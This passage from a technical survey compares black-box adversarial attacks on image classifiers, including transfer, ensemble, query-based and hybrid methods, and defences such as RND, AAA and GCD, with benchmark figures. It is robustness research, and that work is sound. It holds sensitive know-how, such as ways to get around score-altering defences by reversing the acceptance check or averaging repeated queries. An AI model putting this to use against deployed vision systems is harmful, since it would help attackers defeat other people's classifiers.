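Adding V(x) to the gradient at x gives the average gradient of the neighbourhood, so a spike at a single point has little influence. Combining this with momentum gives VMI-FGSM and raises the average attack success rate on the other twelve models from 33.1% to 48.8%. GRA also averages nearby gradients, and takes smaller steps at pixels whose update direction has just reversed.

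MEF goes further and looks for an image whose whole neighbourhood has a high loss, even at the point where the loss is lowest. The usual argument is that the target's loss resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted, so a broad plateau on the surrogate will probably still overlap with the corresponding peak on the target, whereas a narrow peak may miss it. MEF's 75.7% is the best result among the attacks that change only the gradient or the update, which fits this argument, but MEF also samples many more points than I-FGSM.

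Wang and colleagues point out that several methods published after VMI-FGSM don't outperform it. AI-FGTM, which replaces ordinary momentum with the Adam optimiser, has a published average of 36.3%, lower than even MI-FGSM's.

### Changing the surrogate

An ensemble attack uses several surrogates, averaging their probabilities, logits or losses. This can work even if every surrogate fails individually. Suppose one surrogate's margin in the two-pixel example has the gradient (1, −3) and another's has (−3, 1). Used alone, they lead to (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3), where the target's margin is 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, so both attacks fail. The average of the gradients is (−1, −1), which leads to (0.7, 0.7) and fools the target. Averaging helps here because the surrogates make different mistakes that cancel out, and it would not help if both made the same mistake.

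Using several surrogates instead of one greatly raises the success rate on real networks. On the nine benchmark models not used as surrogates, MI-FGSM's average success rate was 27.7% with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and 52.2% with an ensemble of four convolutional networks. The success rate against Swin rose from 28.1% to 65.3%, even though Swin is a vision transformer.

LGV and the Bayesian attack get an ensemble from one trained network. LGV collects models while continuing the training at a high learning rate. The Bayesian attack fine-tunes the surrogate once to estimate a distribution over its weights, then samples models from that distribution and maximises their average loss. Neither attack has to train each surrogate from scratch, but the surrogates all come from the same network and may share its mistakes.

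In BlackboxBench, the Bayesian attack was the best method for targeted transfer and slightly behind SIA for untargeted transfer. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the Bayesian attack averages 63.0% on the nine models above, and LGV averages 44.4%. These figures are hard to compare with the ensemble's 52.2%, because it's unclear whether the attacks used the same surrogates. The benchmark lists the same four for every ensemble attack, but LGV succeeded on only 80.6% of images against Inception-v3, which is low for a model it supposedly had full access to.

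Targeted transfer from a single surrogate almost never worked when Liu and colleagues tested it in 2016, but it now works much more often. With 300 iterations and a ResNet-50 surrogate, L2T, which learns which transformations to combine, makes the twelve other models predict the chosen class 53.0% of the time on average. Its success rate against strong defences is close to zero, at 0.2% on the adversarially trained model and 0% on one protected by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the image.

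### Why perturbations transfer

The formula ε · (A − D) suggests that transfer depends on how similar the two models' gradients are. If models with similar architectures had the most similar gradients, an attacker who guessed the target's type could choose a matching surrogate.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with twelve models from four families. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, while ViT and Swin use self-attention. They attacked each model with examples from every other one, giving 144 combinations including the white-box ones. Every model was noticeably vulnerable to surrogates from its own family. Between families, the pattern was less tidy. ConvNeXt and Swin transferred well to each other even though one relies on convolution and the other on attention. (ConvNeXt borrows many design choices from transformers, which may be part of the reason.)

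They propose a different measure, adversarial divergence. For each model, they estimate the distribution of adversarial perturbations given a clean image, then measure how far apart two models' distributions are. Pairs with lower divergence had higher transfer rates. This is a useful description but explains little, since it is close to saying that perturbations transfer between models with similar perturbations. The attacker also can't calculate the divergence for an unknown target without querying it. The measure may be more practical for building an ensemble, where the attacker owns all the models and can leave out those that are too alike.

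Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, give stronger evidence that a shared architecture is not enough for attacks to transfer. They ran PGD (I-FGSM from a random start) with ε = 4/255 on two ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and one adversarially. Adversarial examples made on the standard network fooled the robust one on 0.4% of images, and those made on the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6%. They counted only images that all the models classified correctly before the attack, so ordinary errors don't inflate these figures.

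To look for a cause, they marked each pixel value as raising the loss, lowering it or having almost no effect, and compared these maps between models. The maps of robust models were similar to one another and concentrated on the object in the picture. The similarity was near zero between two standard models, and between a standard model and a robust one.

A surrogate's gradient can be useful even when its cosine similarity with the target's gradient is near zero. At ε = 16/255, OPS examples from the standard ResNet-50 fooled three other standard models on 71.9% of images. An image has so many pixel values that a slight agreement between gradients can add up to a large effect, as it does for NES, where a cosine of 0.01 is enough to make progress. Averaging over many transformed copies may also reveal an agreement that is hard to detect in a single noisy gradient.

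### Whether robust models make better surrogates

If robust models depend on features that many networks share, their gradients should transfer well. Three studies published between November 2025 and July 2026 tested this and reached different conclusions.

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine attacks on 181 models, taking the defended ones from the public benchmark RobustBench. They found that a surrogate works best when it and the target are either both defended or both undefended. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found instead that adversarially trained surrogates were better against both kinds of target.

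The table compares their ImageNet results. A stronger attack has a higher value where the table reports added error and a lower value where it reports remaining accuracy. The defended surrogate in the middle column is the one with median robustness.

| Surrogate → target | Error added, in points (Fenaux and colleagues, ε = 4/255) | Accuracy left (Awad and colleagues, ε = 16/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 33.2 | 32.9% |
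| Robust → standard | 8.2 | 26.6% |
| Standard → robust | 1.7 | 48.1% |
| Robust → robust | 4.2 | 13.2% |

In both studies, a robust surrogate works better against a robust target, but their findings conflict for standard targets, which are probably more common in practice.

The designs differ in ways that could matter. Awad and colleagues used a budget four times as large and ran a single attack, MIG, which combines momentum with gradients averaged over darkened versions of the image. They trained their robust models on perturbations of 2/255, so the models were only mildly robust. One, DenseNet121, classified 63.5% of clean images correctly, but only 8.1% under a white-box attack at 5/255. RobustBench models are generally built to withstand larger perturbations.

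Wang, Zheng and colleagues used RobustBench models at both budgets, and their results suggest that the budget is the main reason for the disagreement. At 16/255, PGD examples from a robust Swin fooled standard models on 78.5% of images, compared with 6.2% for examples from a standard ResNet-50. This agrees with Awad and colleagues, despite the much more robust surrogate, although the two surrogates differ in architecture as well as training. At 4/255, examples from the robust ResNet-50 fooled its standard counterpart on only 5.6% of images, as reported above. Examples from three other robust models fooled the robust ResNet-50 on about 7% of images, compared with 0.4% for examples from the standard ResNet-50, so matching a robust surrogate to a robust target helped there too.

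A robust model changes its prediction only after a fairly large change to the image, so its gradient probably points towards large, meaningful changes. With a budget of 16/255, the attacker can make enough of such a change to mislead almost any network. With 4/255, the change may fall well short of that, and the attacker does better by exploiting the fine-grained weaknesses that standard models share. BlackboxBench found the same pattern for FIA and DRA, which also produce meaningful changes and need a large budget.

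Wang, Zheng and colleagues are suspicious of results at 16/255 for a related reason. They argue that a perturbation this large can simply damage the image, so that models fail without sharing a particular weakness. Damage from size alone can't fully explain the results, because the 6.2% from the standard ResNet-50 used the same budget. A perturbation of this size evidently does little harm unless its direction is right. Whether a large change to an object's features counts as damage or as a shared weakness is partly a matter of definition. A direct test of the budget explanation would vary only ε and keep the surrogates, targets and attack the same.

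Attacks don't seem to transfer steadily better as the surrogate becomes more robust. Fenaux and colleagues picked ten CIFAR-10 models spread across the range of robustness and used each to attack the other defended models. The correlation between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, depending on the attack. They conclude that the degree of robustness is not a significant factor, but ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

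LGV is an exception to the matching rule. With the median defended surrogate on CIFAR-10, it raised error on undefended targets by 85.9 points, compared with an average of 20.9 across all nine attacks. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that LGV's extra training at a high learning rate undoes the surrogate's robust training, which would make the surrogate match the undefended targets.

Fenaux and colleagues model a game in which the defender chooses whether to deploy a defended model and the attacker chooses a type of surrogate without knowing the defender's choice. Knowing that choice raised the attacker's expected success by at most 1.04 percentage points across the 18 combinations of attack and dataset. The gain is small because the defender's best strategy is nearly always to use a defended model, so the attacker can guess correctly most of the time.

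The game leaves out reasons a company might not defend its model, such as the cost of adversarial training and lower accuracy on ordinary images. If many real services are undefended, guessing "defended" is a serious mistake at small budgets. On ImageNet, this mistake would reduce the added error from about 33 points to 8.

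## Acceptance checks and stopping rules

The acceptance check determines whether a proposed change stays in the image, and the stopping rule determines when the search ends. A transfer-based attacker keeps every change because there are no answers from the target model to show which changes are bad. An attacker who can query the model may reject some changes.

### Four acceptance checks

| Keep the change if | Example | Queries for the check |
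|---|---|---|
| the label is still wrong | Boundary Attack | 1 or 2 |
| the loss improves | Square Attack, SimBA | 1 for Square Attack, 1 or 2 for SimBA |
| the label is wrong, halving the step until it is | HopSkipJump | 1, plus 1 per halving |
| always | basic NES, I-FGSM | 0 |

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues takes one or two queries per proposal. It tests the sideways move first. If the label is still wrong, it adds the step towards the original and tests again. If half of the sideways moves pass, a proposal takes 1.5 queries on average.

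In Square Attack, checking the loss requires only the query that evaluates the candidate, because the attacker compares the result with the current image's loss, stored from an earlier query. Some defences exploit the assumption that this stored loss is still correct.

HopSkipJump shrinks a failed step instead of discarding it, probably because estimating its direction took 100 or more queries. Halving the step ten times takes only ten more queries and cuts it to about a thousandth of its length. The Boundary Attack can discard a failed proposal because each one takes few queries.

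NES can do without an acceptance check because its steps usually help, and later estimates can correct the ones that don't. Saving queries is not the main reason to leave the check out, since it would add only one query to the 30 that NES makes per iteration in BlackboxBench.

### The loss used in the check

SimBA keeps a change if the probability of the true class falls. Square Attack normally uses the margin between the true class and the strongest wrong class, so the two rules can disagree. Suppose a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.60 and two other classes 0.30 and 0.10. A change to 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 passes SimBA's check, but leaves the true class's lead at 0.30. A change to 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02 fails the check, although it cuts the lead to 0.22.

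Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call the first problem "class drift". The true class loses probability, but that probability is spread over so many other classes that none overtakes it. Their remedy, OTS, runs the attack untargeted for a few iterations, then makes the highest-ranked wrong class the target for the rest of the attack.

They tested OTS in 4,500 runs, using 100 images, five standard ImageNet networks and three attacks. Each attack ran untargeted, with OTS, and with an "oracle" target, the class that the untargeted attack eventually reached. Square Attack used cross-entropy, a loss that depends only on the true class's probability. The success rates on ResNet-50, where OTS helped most, were:

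| Attack | Untargeted | OTS | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 43% | 70% | 70% |
| Square Attack, cross-entropy | 81% | 94% | 95% |
| Bandits | 25% | 24% | 25% |

OTS doesn't improve Square Attack when the attack uses its usual margin loss. In a longer test on ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy, 98.0% with cross-entropy and OTS, and 98.7% with margin loss, with or without OTS. Margin loss already rewards raising the score of the strongest rival class, and that class is updated at every query, while OTS selects one class and keeps it. Tariolle and Yger suggest that Bandits doesn't benefit from OTS because estimating a gradient already gives the attack a direction.

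The choice of target strongly affects the success rate. Targeting a random wrong class reduced SimBA's success rate to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%. Targeting the class that ranked second on the clean image worked almost as well as OTS, so most of the benefit requires no exploration. SimBA reached 79% with this target and 80% with OTS, while Square Attack reached 96% with either.

Tariolle and Yger argue that OTS is still useful because the margin loss requires logits, which some attacks don't use. However, the difference between two classes' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so an attacker who sees all the probabilities can compute the logit margin exactly. Using this margin in the acceptance check is the simpler fix. Tariolle and Yger compare losses only on Square Attack, so it is unclear how much SimBA would gain from the same change.

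OTS did not help against two adversarially trained networks. On the robust ResNet-50, the attack either succeeded within 100 iterations or never succeeded for most images, so a better direction could have changed the outcome for only a few.

### When to stop

A score-based attack normally continues while the margin is positive and queries remain, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) sets out.

A label-only attack that starts from a misclassified image can stop once the image is within the perturbation budget, or continue until it no longer makes progress. The Boundary Attack reaches that point when its step towards the original image is close to zero.

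A transfer-based attacker can check only whether the surrogate is fooled, which may happen long before the target is. In the two-pixel example, suppose the surrogate's margin is 1.7 − 2x₁ − x₂, so its gradient matches the target's but its boundary is slightly too close. Two steps of 0.05 on both pixels take the surrogate's margin from 0.2 to −0.1. The target's margin is then still 0.2, and the attack needs two more steps.

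Suya and colleagues found the same problem on real networks when they tested the images from each iteration on the target. The success rate on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while the rate on the target was still low. In targeted attacks on DenseNet201, the success rate of MIDI-FGSM, which combines momentum with random resizing, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran long enough. An attacker who stopped at the first success on the surrogates would have missed most of that gain.

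Waiting for the surrogate's loss to settle is not reliable either. In a targeted attack on DenseNet201, the loss was still improving after success on the target had levelled off, so waiting would have wasted time. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, success peaked at about ten iterations but the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end of the run, so waiting would have made the attack worse. Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success on the target levels off. A real transfer-based attacker can't observe when that happens, although a researcher can.

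### Noise in the answers

A defender can interfere with the acceptance check by making the classifier's answers unreliable. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it. In the two-pixel example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.134 on each pixel gives every margin reading a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or about 0.42.

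| True change in the margin, up or down | Chance that the check gets it wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 48% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 17% |

Because of noise, the attacker accepts a step that worsens the margin by 0.1 about 41% of the time, and rejects a step that improves it by 0.1 just as often. The attacker is less likely to misjudge large steps because their effect is easier to distinguish from the noise.

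These figures assume that the attack takes new readings of both the current and the candidate image for each comparison. An attack that stores its lowest reading instead can do worse, because that reading is probably below the true margin. If the true margin is 0.5 but the stored reading is 0.2, a step that lowers the true margin to 0.4 passes only 25% of the time, compared with 59% when both images are measured again.

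Qin and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong decision is at most

2Lν√d / |h|,

where ν is the size of the defender's noise, d is the number of pixel values, h is the true change in the loss, and L limits how steep the loss can be. This is an upper limit, so it shows when the noise can't do much harm to the attack. It doesn't prove that more noise will do more harm, although the experiments generally agree that it does.

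They tested the defence, called RND, on ResNet-50 with at most 10,000 queries and ν = 0.02. They tuned each attack against it, including how many times the attacker repeated a query and averaged the answers. SimBA had an ℓ2 budget of 5, and the other attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| Attack | Failures without RND | Failures with RND | Average queries without RND | Average queries with RND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
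| NES | 0% | 24.5% | 1,032 | 3,042 |
| Bandits | 2% | 53.6% | 329 | 391 |
| SignHunter | 3% | 31.4% | 264 | 661 |
| Square Attack | 0% | 10.1% | 77 | 82 |
| SimBA | 28.1% | 61.2% | 1,235 | 825 |

The query counts cover successful attacks only, so SimBA's lower count probably means it now succeeds on just the easier images. Square Attack is affected least, as expected of an attack that makes large changes. NES has no acceptance check for the noise to disrupt, but the noise worsens its gradient estimates, and it needs about three times as many queries. The defence also reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 74.9% to 73.0%.

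Byun, Go and Kim (2021) report in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* that even a small amount of input noise neutralises most query-based attacks. Qin and colleagues think such results overstate the protection, because an attacker can respond with larger test steps. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when its test steps and the defender's noise were both 0.01. But larger steps also make the gradient estimate less accurate, which limits how far the attacker can increase them. On ImageNet, increasing them from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

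Averaging repeated answers is another response. With ten readings of each image, the 41% error rate in the example falls to 23%. On ImageNet, asking ten times per image halved Square Attack's failure rate, from 35.3% to 17.1%, within the same budget of 10,000 queries. It slightly raised NES's, from 76.2% to 78.1%, because the attack had far fewer iterations left. (These rates are higher than those in the table because the attacks used fixed, smaller steps.)

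Noise can also trigger the stopping rule too early. In the example, an image with a true margin of 0.1 gets the wrong label 37% of the time, so an attack may stop at an image the model usually labels correctly. That is enough for an attacker who needs only one wrong label, but not for one who needs the model to keep mislabeling the image.

### Scores that point the wrong way

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, alter the scores instead of adding noise. Their defence, AAA, never deliberately changes the label, but makes the margin appear to rise when it is actually falling. The simplest version, AAA-linear, divides the range of possible margins into intervals of width τ and reflects each margin about the midpoint of its interval:

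margin shown = 2 × midpoint − true margin.

Suppose τ is 0.6 in the two-pixel example. The clean image's margin of 0.5 then lies between 0 and 0.6. The midpoint of that interval is 0.3, and the attacker sees a margin of 0.1.

| Image | True margin | Margin shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), clean | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| (0.7, 0.5), raise x₁ | 0.1 | 0.5 | discard |
| (0.5, 0.7), raise x₂ | 0.3 | 0.3 | discard |
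| (0.3, 0.5), lower x₁ | 0.9 | 0.9 | discard |
| (0.5, 0.3), lower x₂ | 0.7 | 1.1 | discard |
| (0.7, 0.7), raise both | −0.1 | −0.5 | misclassified |

An attack that changes one pixel at a time gets stuck at the clean image. Raising both pixels at once still works because it skips the misleading interval.

Reflecting within short intervals keeps the scores fairly close to the truth, which matters to ordinary users. AAA also adjusts overall confidence to match how often the model is right. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.52% to 2.46%.

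With ε = 8/255, Square Attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 0.09% after 2,500 queries. The same attack left accuracy at 49.15% with RND, 67.44% with adversarial training and 80.59% with AAA-linear. With AAA-linear, accuracy had already fallen to 81.36% after 100 queries, and the next 2,400 lowered it by only 0.77 percentage points, as one would expect if the search got stuck.

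An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can reverse the acceptance check and keep changes that seem to make the attack worse. This cut the classifier's accuracy after 100 queries from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore offer a second version, AAA-sine, which replaces the sharp reflections with a smooth wave. It kept accuracy at 76.41% against the reversed attack.

Zheng and colleagues found a similar difference between the two defences in BlackboxBench. RND mainly increased the number of queries that attacks needed, while AAA markedly reduced how often they succeeded.

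### Gradient confusion

AAA alters the scores without accounting for how they depend on the pixels. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* accounts for this with a defence called GCD, which uses the model's gradients to choose scores whose apparent gradient points as far as possible from the true one. GCD keeps the predicted label and limits the total change in the probabilities. It gives identical answers to identical queries, so averaging repeated answers doesn't help the attacker.

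The paper proves a lower bound on the share of wrong decisions in random search. When the defence alters every answer and the random steps are very small, this share is about the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180°. Over 100 iterations of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle stayed around 25–28° with GCD and soon settled at 8–10° with AAA. These angles imply error rates of roughly 15% and 5%, well below the 41% in the noise example. The angle alone therefore probably doesn't explain how well GCD works, especially since Square Attack's steps are far from small.

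The measured protection is strong. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries, the attacks succeeded on these shares of CIFAR-10 images:

| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| RND, ν = 0.01 | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| AAA-sine | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| GCD | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

Square Attack's successes against GCD took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 on the undefended model. The initial stripes or the first few squares presumably caused most of these misclassifications, before misleading scores could affect the search.

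GCD doesn't outperform AAA everywhere. On a vision transformer for ImageNet, Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images with GCD and 26.7% with AAA. The paper also reports results for two attacks designed to get around defences. One averages repeated answers, and the other, Pendulum, reverses direction when progress stalls. The better of the two succeeded on 40.5% of images with AAA and 30.1% with GCD, which the paper presents as evidence for GCD. But neither attack was well adapted to GCD, since ordinary Square Attack succeeded more often against it. GCD still does better when each defence is judged by the strongest of the three attacks, with a success rate of 33.8% compared with 40.5% for AAA.

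GCD leaves accuracy unchanged but distorts the scores more than AAA and RND do. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for RND. GCD also makes classifying an image take about 15% longer.

Since AAA and GCD preserve the label, neither protects against an attacker who uses only the label. Chen, Huang and colleagues considered this a minor gap because label-only attacks needed thousands of queries at the time. The fastest ones no longer do. DPAttack, for example, fooled ResNet-50 on more than half of the images within 50 queries.

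## Combining steps from different attacks

Hybrid attacks use both a surrogate and queries, so they are a good test of whether steps from one family work in another. Suya and colleagues divide them into those that use a surrogate to help a query-based search and those that use the target's outputs to improve the surrogates. Hybrids can be divided more finely by the step at which they use the surrogate.

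| Where the surrogate enters | Attacks | What the queries are for |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Hybrid-Square, CISA | finishing what a transfer attack began |
| Directions to test | PRGF, Subspace Attack, PARS-OPT | measuring the slope along each direction |
| Search space | BASES | choosing how much weight each surrogate gets |
| Generator of perturbations | MCG | adapting the generator to the target |

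CISA and PARS-OPT need only labels. The other attacks use scores.

### How PRGF weighs the surrogate's gradient

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, started from RGF, a gradient estimator much like NES that compares each test image with the current one. Their attack, PRGF, changes only the directions that RGF tests. Each direction is

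u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w,

where v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one, and w is a fresh random direction of length one at right angles to v. With λ = 1, every test is along the surrogate's gradient. With λ = 1/d, where d is the number of pixel values, the directions are as good as random.

The best λ depends on α, the cosine between v and the target's true gradient, and on q, the number of tests per estimate. If α is negative, the attacker reverses v. Writing m for d + 2q − 2, the rule is:

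- λ = 0 if α² is at most 1/m;
- λ = 1 if α² is at least (2q − 1)/m;
- otherwise λ = (1 − α²)(α²m − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴dm − 1).

So λ rises as the surrogate gets better and falls as the attacker can afford more tests.

The attacker doesn't know α, but estimating it is much easier than estimating the whole gradient. The value of α is the slope along v divided by the length of the true gradient. Measuring the slope takes one extra query. To estimate the length, the attacker measures the slopes along ten random directions, averages their squares, multiplies by d and takes the square root. Cheng, Dong and colleagues re-estimated the length only every ten iterations, because it changes slowly.

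For Inception-v3, d is 268,203 and the experiments used q = 50, so the rule uses only the surrogate once α reaches about 0.019. The table applies the rule to four values of α. For comparison, 50 random directions alone give an estimate with a cosine of 0.0137.

| α, surrogate alone | λ | Cosine of PRGF's estimate | Cosine if v is one separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.0138 | 0.0144 |
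| 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.0146 | 0.0168 |
| 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.0163 | 0.0202 |
| 0.020 | 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0241 |

The last column describes an attacker who tests v once and uses the other 49 tests on random directions at right angles to it. This method beats PRGF in every row. PRGF uses the best λ for its way of sampling, but the sampling is wasteful because all 50 directions have a component along v, so the tests repeatedly measure the slope along v. In the last row, PRGF does use fewer queries, because with λ = 1 it returns v without making the 50 tests.

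Cheng, Dong and colleagues tested PRGF in untargeted ℓ2 attacks on ImageNet, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and at most 10,000 queries. Every version in the table succeeded on at least 96% of images. The figures are the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| PRGF, λ fixed at 0.5 | 1,119 | 710 | 635 |
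| PRGF, λ fixed at 0.05 | 1,021 | 624 | 511 |
| PRGF, best λ | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| RGF in a subspace | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| PRGF in a subspace, best λ | 649 | 250 | 232 |

PRGF's query savings over RGF depend more on choosing λ, the weight given to the surrogate's gradient, than on having a surrogate. With λ fixed at 0.5, PRGF uses only 5–15% fewer queries than RGF. The surrogate's gradient is most useful at the start of an attack and becomes less useful as the image changes, so no fixed λ suits the whole run.

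An attack can also combine the surrogate with a subspace of 50 × 50 tiles per colour, though the benefits overlap. On Inception-v3, the subspace reduces the number of queries by 30% when the attack has no surrogate but by only 13% when it has one.

A surrogate can help most when a defence makes query results unreliable. Against a defence that randomly transforms each image before classifying it, RGF succeeded on 19.5% of images and PRGF, which also uses a surrogate, on 60.4%. The surrogate made little difference against a defence that uses a trained network to remove noise from the image, where the rates were 50.3% and 51.4%.

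### Other ways to use surrogate directions

*Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) keeps the Bandits attack, which corrects a running estimate of the gradient with two queries per iteration, but replaces its random directions with gradients from surrogate models. At each iteration, the attack picks one surrogate at random and computes that model's gradient at the current image.

An attack that tests only the directions of surrogate gradients can't correct a mistake that all the surrogates share. Suppose the only surrogate in the two-pixel example gives the direction (1, −1). The attacker can measure the slope along that direction, but repeating the test won't show that raising both pixels would work. One test along (1, 1) would give the other component of the gradient.

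Yan and colleagues get more varied gradients from each surrogate by randomly switching off parts of it first. They also tried adding random directions, but this didn't help much, presumably because a random direction is far less useful in 268,203 dimensions than in two.

The swap required no redesign of the rest of Bandits. On Inception-v3, it reduced average queries from 887 to 462, the median from 222 to 96, and failures from 4.2% to 1.1%. On SENet, another ImageNet network, the average fell from 1,055 to 456 and failures fell from 6.4% to 1.9%.

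Using a surrogate's gradient takes more work in a label-only attack. ARS-OPT searches for a direction that minimises g, the distance to the boundary, so it needs the gradient of g rather than of a loss. The attacker can't back-propagate through the binary search that measures g. PARS-OPT, which adds surrogates to ARS-OPT, therefore finds the surrogate's boundary along the current direction and differentiates the surrogate's margin there, holding the distance fixed. The result is proportional to the gradient of the surrogate's g. PARS-OPT then measures the slope of the target's g along that gradient separately, instead of mixing the gradient into every test as PRGF does.

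*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports these average ℓ2 distances on Inception-v4:

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 12.69 |
| With two surrogates | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.32 |
| In a subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 7.38 |
| In a subspace, with two surrogates | 20.52 | 3.45 | 8.33 |

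Surrogates and subspaces each help a lot in untargeted attacks, but using both is worse than using surrogates alone. In targeted attacks, adding surrogates to the subspace version makes it worse, including on Swin, where the distance rises from 3.79 to 4.80. One possible reason, which the paper doesn't test, is that gradients towards a chosen class transfer poorly, so the surrogates move the search out of a good subspace without helping much.

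### Searching over surrogates or tuning a generator

BASES searches over the weights of an ensemble of surrogates. It computes a perturbation on the weighted ensemble, queries the target with the perturbed input, and adjusts the weights. With ten surrogates, the search has ten variables instead of hundreds of thousands.

The margins of the two surrogates in the earlier ensemble example have gradients (1, −3) and (−3, 1). If the first surrogate has weight p and the second has weight 1 − p, the combined gradient is (4p − 3, 1 − 4p). Both entries are negative for any p between 0.25 and 0.75, and the perturbation then reaches (0.7, 0.7) and fools the target. An attacker who starts at p = 1 sees a target margin of 0.7, then 0.3 at p = 0, and succeeds at p = 0.5.

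In MCG, the attacker trains a generator, a network that produces perturbations, on tasks built from surrogates so that it can adapt to a new target after a few queries (Song, Go and Jung, 2026, *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*). MCG extends CG-Attack, which also adapts a generator to the target.

Song and colleagues found that, with at most 100 queries per image, MCG succeeded on 82.6% of images against ResNet-50, compared with 44.0% for CG-Attack. MCG's successful attacks on ResNet-50 took 4.2 queries on average, too few for much tuning, so most of them probably came from the generator as trained on the surrogates. Against Swin, MCG succeeded on only 23.8% of images, and its successful attacks took 30.8 queries on average. The preparation was also slow, with about 19 hours of training and then about 17 minutes per image.

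### CISA: a surrogate for an attacker with only labels

The Customized Iteration and Sampling Attack (CISA) uses a surrogate's gradients to find a misclassified image close to the original, then samples random changes to shrink the perturbation. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes it as an extension of the Boundary Attack that estimates the distance to the nearby decision boundary.

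This particularly suits a label-only attacker, who learns nothing from labels at the clean image but can use a surrogate's gradient there. In the two-pixel example, an attacker whose surrogate gives the right gradient signs reaches the misclassified point (0.7, 0.7) in four steps of 0.05, using four queries if they query the target after each step. Binary search then ends near (0.667, 0.667), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.236 from the clean image. The attacker doesn't need random noise or a photograph of another class as a starting point.

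Zheng and colleagues credit the surrogate for CISA's strong results among label-only attacks in BlackboxBench. But they compare complete attacks, so the results don't show how much the surrogate contributes and how much the sampling does.

### Trying transfer first

A simple hybrid attack can outperform a much more elaborate one. ODS-RGF uses varied surrogate gradients as test directions for RGF, and its designers reported that it outperformed Square Attack, which uses no surrogate. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison with four surrogates and added their own method, Hybrid-Square. It computes adversarial examples on the surrogates, sends them to the target, and runs Square Attack only on the images whose adversarial examples fail to transfer.

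| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | 100% | 117 |

Suya and colleagues say that all three attacks had access to the surrogates, but plain Square Attack has no step that uses them. The comparison between the first two rows is therefore partly between an attacker that uses surrogates and one that doesn't.

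The average of 117 queries implies that transfer nearly always worked. If the remaining images took the usual 2,317 queries each, only about 5% of images needed Square Attack. Those images were probably harder than average, so the share was probably even smaller. ODS-RGF, by contrast, spends many queries on images that a transfer attack run to completion would have solved with one.

This preliminary experiment on one task shows the value of trying transfer first. It doesn't show that Square Attack is the better way to continue, because it doesn't include ODS-RGF with the same first step. If transfer rarely works, as with many targeted attacks and defended models, the first step saves few queries and good test directions could matter more.

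Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from other papers on hybrids. The main comparisons for PRGF and Subspace Attack are with NES, Bandits and other attacks that don't use surrogate classifiers. They show that surrogates save queries, but not that using them to choose test directions is better than trying a transfer attack and then running an ordinary query-based one. PRGF behaves somewhat like a transfer attack at first, when λ is high, so some of its savings may come from the same easy images.

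### Pairs of transfer attacks

Transfer-based attacks are the easiest to combine, because many of them change different parts of I-FGSM. Zheng and colleagues took 15 of them and tested 98 of the 105 possible pairs in untargeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget. The other seven were presumably the pairs they marked as incompatible, likely because both attacks replace the same part.

Most combinations were stronger than their components. Those that included SIA, which transforms each block of the image differently, succeeded on 75.1% of target images on average. The best pair, at 78.5%, combined SIA with an ensemble that averages the logits of several surrogates. SIA with CWA, another ensemble attack, reached 77.1%. The best pair was only 3.4 percentage points above the average for combinations with SIA, and some of that difference may come from using more surrogate models.

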